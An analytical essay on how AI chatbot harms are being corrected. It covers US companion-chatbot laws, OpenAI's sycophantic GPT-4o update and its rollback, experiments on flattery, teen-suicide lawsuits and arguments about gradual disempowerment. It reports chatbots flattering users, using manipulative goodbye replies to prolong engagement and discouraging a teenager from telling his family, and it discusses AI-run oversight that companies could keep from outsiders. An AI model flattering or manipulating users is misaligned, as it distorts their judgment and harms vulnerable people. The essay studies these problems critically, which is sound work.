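California came close to regulating optimization for engagement. As introduced, SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. That rule covered users of all ages and was still in the bill in July 2025, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 243*. Lawmakers removed it before the governor signed the bill in October. The final law requires companies to remind minors every three hours to take a break, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. A minor who chats for two hours and 50 minutes every evening would never see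 a reminder. The governor also vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations with them.

California tried again in 2026 with SB 1119, called Adam's Law. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits minors to an hour at a time and two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots. It also requires companies to turn off notifications and, with some exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds, memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must either determine users' ages or give everyone the same protections. They must also try to stop their chatbots from discouraging breaks, claiming to have feelings, simulating romantic interest in a child or excessively flattering a child.

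As with Meta's settlement, the time limit reduces what a company gains from prolonging minors' conversations but doesn't forbid attempts to prolong them. SB 1119 may also leave a gap in protection, because it deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but most of the new protections start six months later.

New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), was signed on October 28, 2026. It prohibits replies to minors that optimize engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company writes its own guardrails, so it could satisfy this clause by having weak ones. The law's bans on flattery, emotional appeals, and suggestions of a personal relationship are stricter, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

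New York bans chatbots from telling minors "Please don't leave, I need you," which is plainly an emotional appeal. But a company could argue that a curiosity hook such as "I want to say one more thing" breaks neither New York's law nor California's, because it is polite, makes no claim to feelings, and doesn't openly discourage a break. China's December 2025 draft addressed the tactic more directly by forbidding companies to obstruct users who want to leave or to make dependence a design goal.

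Congress has done less. According to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Here To Help Or Harm—or Both?*, the GUARD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18 and require all chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they aren't human. Meta's national settlement does not include the ban on romantic chats that New Mexico won in court. Gioino reports that New Mexico's attorney general was drafting a state law on chatbots before that settlement.

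### Free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the engagement clause in SB 243. It argued that courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting what adults may experience.

Lawmakers can answer part of this objection by covering only minors, as both 2026 laws largely do. They are also in a stronger legal position when they regulate time, memory and notifications, because a court can apply those rules without judging what the chatbot says. A regulator enforcing a ban on flattery has to read the reply and decide whether the praise was deserved. According to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum noted that New York's law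 leaves several categories broadly worded or undefined. It is unclear whether a chatbot that tells a student "great question" would break the law.

### What users could lose

De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Memory may be part of that benefit, since it is hard to feel heard by someone who forgets what you told them. New York's law bars chatbots from using personal or health information that a minor shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. It has no safety exception, so if a girl mentions self-harm on Monday, the chatbot apparently can't take that into account on Tuesday. California's memory rule does exempt information needed to keep a child safe.

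New York's law also covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. The Business Council of New York State warns in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the law would effectively ban minors from tools they increasingly need. Ambrose makes a similar argument against bans and age checks, and prefers transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards. Supporters can point out that teenagers also use general assistants as companions, and that a law covering only apps sold as companions would miss those conversations. In one survey cited by Mondaq, 42% of teenagers said that they or their peers had used AI as a friend or companion.

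The benefits of companion chatbots don't depend on every feature that holds users' attention. A chatbot can listen to a lonely person without keeping them up at night. Warmth and memory are harder to judge because they may help one user and make another dependent. Experiments that turn these features off for random groups of users could measure the difference, and the companies are best placed to run them.

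### Small providers

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) estimates that more than 100 companion apps exist worldwide, with new ones appearing constantly. If Character.AI excludes teenagers, they can look for an app whose developer doesn't know about California's law. The two apps that most often responded manipulatively when users said goodbye were not the ones that drew the best-known lawsuits.

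SB 1119 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032. This probably exempts most specialist companion apps, so the audits would mainly apply to large technology companies. Startups had complained about disproportionate costs, according to California State Assembly's *SB 1119*. Small companies still have to follow the other rules, and a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost them up to $50 million. But the penalties will only deter violations if prosecutors learn of them and can reach the company. App stores could help by removing apps that ignore the rules.

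### Has the response been faster than for social media?

New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect 13 months after Garcia's suit made them a national issue, and the state's ban on unsafe features will take effect 26 months after the suit. For social media, a federal appeals court upheld most of California's law on feeds four years after the first articles on Facebook's documents, and Meta accepted binding changes to its design almost five years after those articles.

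The comparison depends on the starting date. Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop using Italians' data in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Counting from that order, New York's ban will have taken 47 months, almost as long as California's law on feeds.

Chatbots make the first two steps of the correction chain easier. A parent who finds a disturbing conversation has a record of what the product said, while harm from a feed may be spread over thousands of videos made by other people. Lawmakers have also been able to copy their work on social media. New York's second law takes its age-checking methods from the state's law on feeds, and California's daily limit for chatbots is two hours, the same limit Meta accepted for Instagram and Facebook. Ambrose objects to this copying and argues that age verification and bans haven't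 worked for social media either.

No law has yet led to published evidence that users are better off. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A drop in that number could mean that fewer users are in distress or that the software has become worse at detecting distress.

Outside researchers could instead repeat the test of how the apps reply to goodbyes. Another 1,000 replies from the same five apps would give them a good chance of detecting a drop of about six percentage points in the rate of manipulative replies. To check the new laws' effect, they would need accounts registered to minors. A lower rate would show that the chatbots had changed, but not that teenagers felt better.

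## How have flattery and overuse in AI assistants been corrected so far?

OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a companion, but people ask it about quarrels, symptoms and business plans, and an assistant that simply agrees with them can do harm. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that users complained at once, and the company withdrew it within days. Later that year, OpenAI withdrew a milder but still sycophantic version, then restored it after users complained about losing it.

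### The April 2025 update

In the last stage of training, a chat model writes replies to prompts, OpenAI scores them, and training adjusts the model toward replies that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe, and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Engineers had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

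An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Someone asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. A frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 25% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.825 to 0.75. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. Any weight above 40% favors the flattering reply, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery. People also tend to rate a reply before they have acted on it, so a thumbs-up can't show whether the advice was any good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

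The update did well in most checks before launch. Its results were generally good on prepared questions and in the A/B test. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. But the A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it rewarded much the same reactions as the new training signal. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a test for it in 2022.

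Some expert testers had doubts about the new version of ChatGPT, and the team responsible for the chatbot's tone said it felt off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the test liked it, a decision the company later called wrong. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI may mean only that the concern never became a formal finding, but the employees' account makes the decision to launch look worse.

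OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about absurd praise. One had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and got a reply saying the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Facebook had taken 14 months to stop rewarding angry reactions, which also involved changing a weight. But OpenAI's problem was a sudden and obvious change, and complaints work best at correcting changes of that kind.

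OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. The second promise could strengthen the third step of the correction chain, the decision to act, because testers' doubts could then outweigh a rising metric. The company also said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which may be a better proxy than a thumbs-up. But people can be satisfied for months with an assistant that keeps telling them they are right.

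The rollback also left a lot of flattery in place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and those updates included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. Loud complaints from users had led the company to remove the worst flattery, but GPT-4o remained the default until August.

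### Do people want flattery?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people described a conflict and readers voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, seems to mean percentage points, since the human rate for these posts was zero.

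When they clearly took a side, the models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The median model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed about one in ten of them.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the readers. In the third, participants discussed one of their own real conflicts with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows the effect of the flattering replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

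| Participants' rating | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A company that chose between flattering and critical replies based on users' ratings would choose the flattering ones, even though they made people less willing to apologize. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 50% apologized or admitted fault after a flattering reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

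The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism, and some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Some participants in the third experiment may have been right about their own conflict, in which case refusing to apologize did no harm. The researchers measured what people intended after a single conversation, so they don't know how many would have come back or what months of agreement would do.

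Neither a warm, human-like tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to reconcile. The AI disclosures that companion chatbot laws require are therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery. More encouragingly for developers, the result on tone suggests that an assistant can be friendly without distorting people's judgment, as long as it doesn't endorse whatever they do.

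### The model users wanted back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. After they protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says these users needed more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. These are reasonable wishes, but OpenAI could hardly tell from such complaints how many users missed the tone and how many missed being agreed with.

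Competition added to the pressure. OpenAI had accepted a less flattering product that August, but by October its managers were treating users' cool response as an emergency. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

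OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily users in the hundreds of millions, which would mean several hundred thousand people still chose it. The percentage also understates how popular the model was among the paying subscribers who could choose it. If only one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Developers can still build products on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

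The protests also influenced later models. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and people can now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth. If these settings change only the tone, the experiments suggest they should do little harm to people's judgment. OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on whether a friendlier ChatGPT also agrees with users more often.

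### Has mild flattery fallen?

The best independent evidence of improvement concerns people in crisis. In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. But it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, although it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

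Those tests don't establish whether GPT-5 agrees less with someone who wants to hear that a quarrel was all their sister's fault. Cheng and colleagues' results don't either, because they compared GPT-4o only with other models of its generation. OpenAI fixed conspicuous flattery within days, but this evidence doesn't show that mild flattery that users welcome has become less common. To find out, researchers could give each new model the same Reddit posts and publish how often it sides with the poster. They would also have to test the friendlier settings and long conversations, since a model might do well on single questions under its default settings and still flatter people who have talked to it for weeks.

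Users are unlikely to demand that research. They complained in April because the flattery was ridiculous, but they have little reason to suspect a plausible reply that takes their side. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often called sycophantic models "objective" or "honest".

### Heavy use and distress

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT after testers of a more human-like voice feature told the chatbot they would miss it. The company worked with MIT researchers to analyze survey responses from more than 4,000 users and run a month-long trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The voice feature made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

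MIT Media Lab cautions that the link between long daily use and worse outcomes is a correlation. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, long conversations may take time away from friends, or both. A trial that randomly assigned some heavy users to cut back, like the experiments in which people quit Facebook, would be better evidence.

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI also analyzed a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how many of these people ChatGPT had made worse, because some would have had psychosis or mania anyway. They also can't show that the newer model helped, because there are no comparable figures for GPT-4o. If OpenAI repeated the analysis every few months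 and published the results, outsiders could see whether the rates were changing.

ChatGPT now encourages people to take breaks during long sessions. Instagram's experience with similar reminders is a reason not to expect much from them.

### The lawsuits and the safeguards for teenagers

The first prominent suit concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI published a post about planned safeguards the same day. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but denies responsibility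 and attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

The Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), signed in February, lists Raine among the California cases to be coordinated. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. In April, a federal judge let a related suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg proceed. Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions.

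OpenAI is also contesting whether product law applies. In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agreed, strict products liability claims like the Raines' would probably fail, though negligence claims might survive. The plaintiffs amended those suits, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

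Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase engagement and make users dependent. The April update supports part of this accusation, because OpenAI, despite its testers' doubts, launched a version that brought people back more often. But the company withdrew that version within days, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate plan to hook users with flattery.

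OpenAI has added protections for minors. Parents can receive an alert if their child tells ChatGPT about plans for self-harm. By January 2026, the company had introduced software in most markets that predicts whether a user is under 18. These changes came much sooner after the Raines' suit than Instagram's Teen Accounts did after Haugen's disclosures. But a later case raises doubts about how well they work. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that it never alerted them.

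No court has tested the family's claims, and one case can't show how often the safeguards fail. Outside researchers could test which messages trigger an alert, as they tested Instagram's safety tools. They can't see how many alerts OpenAI sends, how many teenagers its software mistakes for adults, or how many known crises produced no alert, but OpenAI could report those figures.

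## Does social media's record predict what will happen with AI?

OpenAI quickly withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. This could mean that companies will correct AI's harms faster than social media's, or only that this harm was unusually easy to notice.

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to a new one to suggest how it will turn out. Social media is an obvious reference class for AI assistants because companies tune both products with user feedback, A/B tests and usage figures. But it offers few independent cases, since most of the evidence concerns Meta, and its rivals copied many of its features and faced the same courts. People may also choose this comparison because social media went badly.

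In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Cruise, which had a worse safety record than Waymo, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025. Harm from a social media feed is much harder to attribute, and regulators were slow to act on it.

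### How AI assistants differ from social media

| Feature | Social media | AI assistants | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of revenue | Mostly ads | Subscriptions, business customers and, since 2026, ads | Likelier, but less so as ads grow |
| Business customers | Advertisers, who check sales | Also firms that check the output | Likelier for errors at work |
| Switching | Hard, because friends stay behind | Easier | Likelier for faults users dislike |
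| Effect of one person's use on others | Strong | Weaker so far | Likelier |
| Visibility to outsiders | Personal feeds, some public posts | Private chats, but anyone can test a model | Mixed |
| Rollback | Quick to do, slow to decide | Days in the best-known case | Likelier for models the company hosts |
| Legal immunity | Section 230 blocks many claims | Weaker, because the company's own model writes the text | Likelier, but largely untested |
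| First rules on design | About 17 years after the News Feed | About three years after ChatGPT | Likelier |

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so that is less than $1 per user a year. Meta, which gets almost all its revenue from ads, takes in more than $55 a year for each daily user. OpenAI therefore has much less to lose, for now, from a change that shortens conversations. But its ad business is growing quickly. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that the October expansion took ads to 89 countries, though only on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI is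 heading for $2.5 billion in "booked" ad revenue this year, which probably includes orders for ads it hasn't yet shown.

Ads can make extra messages profitable. Suppose a message costs half a cent to answer and ads bring in one cent per message on average. A hundred extra messages then add 50 cents to the profit from a free user, but they cost the company 50 cents if the user pays a flat subscription and sees no ads. The company might still want subscribers to chat longer, because people who use a product more are more likely to renew. With a $20 subscription, the extra messages would cover their cost if they raised the chance of renewal by 2.5 percentage points.

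AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that OpenAI has five principles for its ads, including keeping answers independent of ads and putting users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. An executive said OpenAI turns down partners who want it to go further. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* explains that separate models choose the ads and write the answers, but cautions that this is OpenAI's own account and lacks independent evidence. Even if the separation were complete, an answer could still end with a question tuned to keep the user chatting, and every further message is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI was also under pressure to raise use before it had any ads, since its managers were already pursuing a target for daily users in October 2025.

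Business customers can be good judges of a product when they see the results. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. But customers mainly check what they are paying for. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that ad agencies had complained that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads. The agencies had no similar reason to ask whether the conversations left users better off.

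There is some evidence that people can easily switch between chatbots. PYMNTS found that 80% of people who use AI tools have tried ChatGPT and 48% have tried Google's Gemini, so at least 28% have tried both. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January 2026 to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, after its maker, Anthropic, ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots. But people who downloaded Claude may have kept using ChatGPT. Competition can also reward companies for harmful traits that users enjoy. For example, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o partly because users missed its warmth.

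The collective trap is also weaker for assistants, because someone who quits ChatGPT doesn't lose touch with friends. That could change if schools and employers come to expect everyone to use an assistant. Some of the people harmed can't leave, because they aren't users. If ChatGPT wrongly tells a user she's right in a quarrel with her sister, the sister is harmed too.

Outsiders can test assistants more easily than feeds, because a feed depends on what each user has done before. Researchers gave 11 models the same Reddit posts, for example, and compared the answers. But short tests can't show what happens over months of private conversation, or how many people come to harm.

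The rollback of GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it looks. Facebook could have changed its weights in days too, had it decided to. OpenAI could also restore an older model because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor put such models only months behind the most capable closed ones in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

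The best evidence on whether chatbot companies have legal immunity is the ruling that let the suit over Character.AI proceed, but no higher court will review it. Lawmakers acted sooner than they did with social media. New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect three years after ChatGPT's release, while the EU's rules on the design of large platforms began to apply almost 17 years after Facebook launched the News Feed. But few of the early chatbot laws limit what companies optimize for.

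Most of these differences should speed up correction, but mainly for harms that someone notices and dislikes. Users who enjoy mild flattery have no reason to switch products, a business that wants satisfied customers may welcome it, and a court would struggle to decide how much flattery is excessive. For harms like this, social media's record of slow correction may be the better guide.

### How proxies could do lasting damage

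Some researchers worry about proxies on a much larger scale. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compares persuading a voter to support a candidate with helping him decide whether he should. A persuader can try many approaches and keep what works, but this method can't be used to help the voter decide, because there is no quick way to measure whether he chose well. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps people pursue goals they can measure more than goals they can't.

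Christiano then applies this to institutions such as police forces, which might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first they might do so by preventing crime, but eventually they would hide their failures and suppress complaints. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. These failures don't require AI systems that seek power. Christiano discusses influence-seeking systems separately, and social media offers little evidence about them.

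Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add a reason why institutions might stop serving people. People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. About 60% of US economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put every state in that position by doing most of the work and generating most of the tax revenue.

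Combined, the two arguments have six premises:

1. Institutions pursue measures, such as profit or reported crime, that only partly match what people want.
2. AI makes institutions much better at improving those measures.
3. Institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation.
4. AI replaces so much human work that institutions need people far less.
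5. People fail to correct the growing mismatch while they still can.
6. After that, they can't regain control.

Only premise 5 depends on correction failing. Christiano expects people to cope for a while by recognizing the problems, improving the proxies and restricting the worst abuses. But he expects that as the systems become too complex for people to understand, people will need AI to design the repairs and will have to judge those repairs by something measurable. The repairs would then have the same weakness as the systems they are meant to fix.

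Kulveit and colleagues explain why one institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If AI takes people's jobs, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This protects people from poverty but makes them depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Meanwhile, companies can use their growing profits to influence the government and public opinion.

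*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* expresses doubt that the outcome it critiques is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't claim that any of its objections is decisive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption.

### Would slow change leave enough time?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions will have time to respond, because a new AI method affects society only after companies have built products with it and people have changed how they work, and both take time. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. Over a 40-year transition, institutions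 that need eight years for each repair could complete five in a row.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI, partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Competition can push companies to neglect safety, but governments have dealt with this before in meatpacking, steamboats and aviation by making companies bear the cost of their accidents, as the deterrence model recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may increase inequality and weaken democracy and the press, but they consider such harms unlikely to be existential. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) are similarly skeptical of claims that future AI will dissolve human institutions.

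This case is strongest for hospitals, factories and government offices, which have to reorganize their work before they can rely on AI. It is weaker for consumer chatbots, because ChatGPT gained more than a billion weekly users in under four years, and an update that makes it more flattering can reach most of them in days. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the popularity of AI companions and some of the harms of sycophancy surprised most observers. They add that some widely predicted harms, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, have not materialized.

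A slow harm, such as lost sleep, gives institutions time to act but can also be harder to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and repair harm instead of restricting who can have powerful AI. That requires many agencies to work well together, and they admit that American government is poor at this. They note that even measures both sides of the debate support, such as transparency requirements, have not led to concrete federal action.

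*AI is not normal technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning from history. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they may not continue to resemble those of past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has no useful reference class from which to calculate probabilities, but they use electricity and computers as one when they predict how fast AI will spread. That may be reasonable for the next decade, but they acknowledge that they don't know what comes after the world they describe. As a legal review in Jotwell points out, their argument gives no reason to delay laws against harms that people already suffer.

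### What if AI does the checking?

People carried out every step of correcting social media, from answering surveys to judging Meta in court. Correction could weaken if AI measured the harms, wrote the reports and did the work everyone depended on.

A company that replaced its safety researchers with AI agents might learn more about its users than Meta ever did. But the company would decide what the agents studied and whom they could tell. Unless it let them report to outsiders, it would no longer have to worry about someone like Haugen leaking the results. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about governments, which now need officials and soldiers who can refuse orders.

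Dependence on AI would also make it harder to decide to act. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people will eventually be unable to undo the changes because nearly everyone active in the world, by then including AI systems, won't want them to. A government could hardly switch off the AI that collected its taxes and ran its hospitals, even with good evidence that something was wrong.

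AI can also help correct harms. The blogger who worked out what X's ranking code rewards had help from an AI tool, and a regulator could use one to send millions of test messages to a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help people detect deceptive AI. Much depends on who controls the AI used for checking. A regulator with its own tools could find problems that a company had missed or hidden, but one that relied on the company's tools would have to trust the company's results.

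A simple model shows why the disagreement is hard to settle early. Let x be the gap between what institutions do and what people want, on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that optimization adds d points a year. If people can always remove a fifth of the gap each year, it changes by

d − 0.2x

points a year. If people lose power to correct the gap as it grows, and have none left at 100, it changes by

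d − 0.2x(1 − x/100)

| Points added each year | If correction keeps its strength | If correction weakens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The gap settles at 15 | The gap settles at 18 |
| 6 | The gap settles at 30 | The gap reaches 100 after about 51 years |

In the weakening case, people can never remove more than 5 points a year, so they can keep up if change adds 3 points a year but not if it adds 6. The model therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor if change is slow enough. But after five years at 6 points a year, the gap is 19 if correction keeps its strength and 20 if it weakens, so nobody could tell from those years whether correction was weakening. The numbers are invented and real institutions are far less regular, but a record from a time when people could still correct institutions can't show how well they would manage after losing much of that power.

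### Which premises can social media test?

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric is good evidence for the premise that institutions pursue measures that only partly match what people want. The record also supports part of the claim about AI's power to raise those measures. Recommender systems are a kind of AI, and ranking kept people on Twitter longer while showing them political posts they liked less. But the average effects on wellbeing were small or undetectable, so this evidence doesn't show that optimizing an imperfect measure usually does great damage.

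Social media's record is mixed evidence on whether harms from AI will be corrected. Meta knew about several harms for years and made its largest changes only after states sued it. Still, partial repairs came roughly five to eight years after the first good evidence of harm. They came despite Section 230 and the collective trap, which protect AI assistants less well, so harms from AI could be easier to correct. But social media may have been easier to correct in other ways. Meta still needed its staff and advertisers, had to obey judges, and could reverse a bad change by editing code, although some users suffered lasting harm.

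We can't use social media's history to test the remaining premises. Facebook never did most of the work that governments and companies depend on, so its history can't show whether they would neglect people they no longer needed, or whether people could regain control afterward. Partial success in repairing a reversible harm over five to eight years is little evidence of how people would handle a harm that becomes permanent within three years.

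Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how far AI is replacing people's influence, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the share of popular media they produce. If those shares rose quickly while correcting harms still took years, social media would become a worse guide to AI, because the kinds of people who corrected Meta's products would have less influence.
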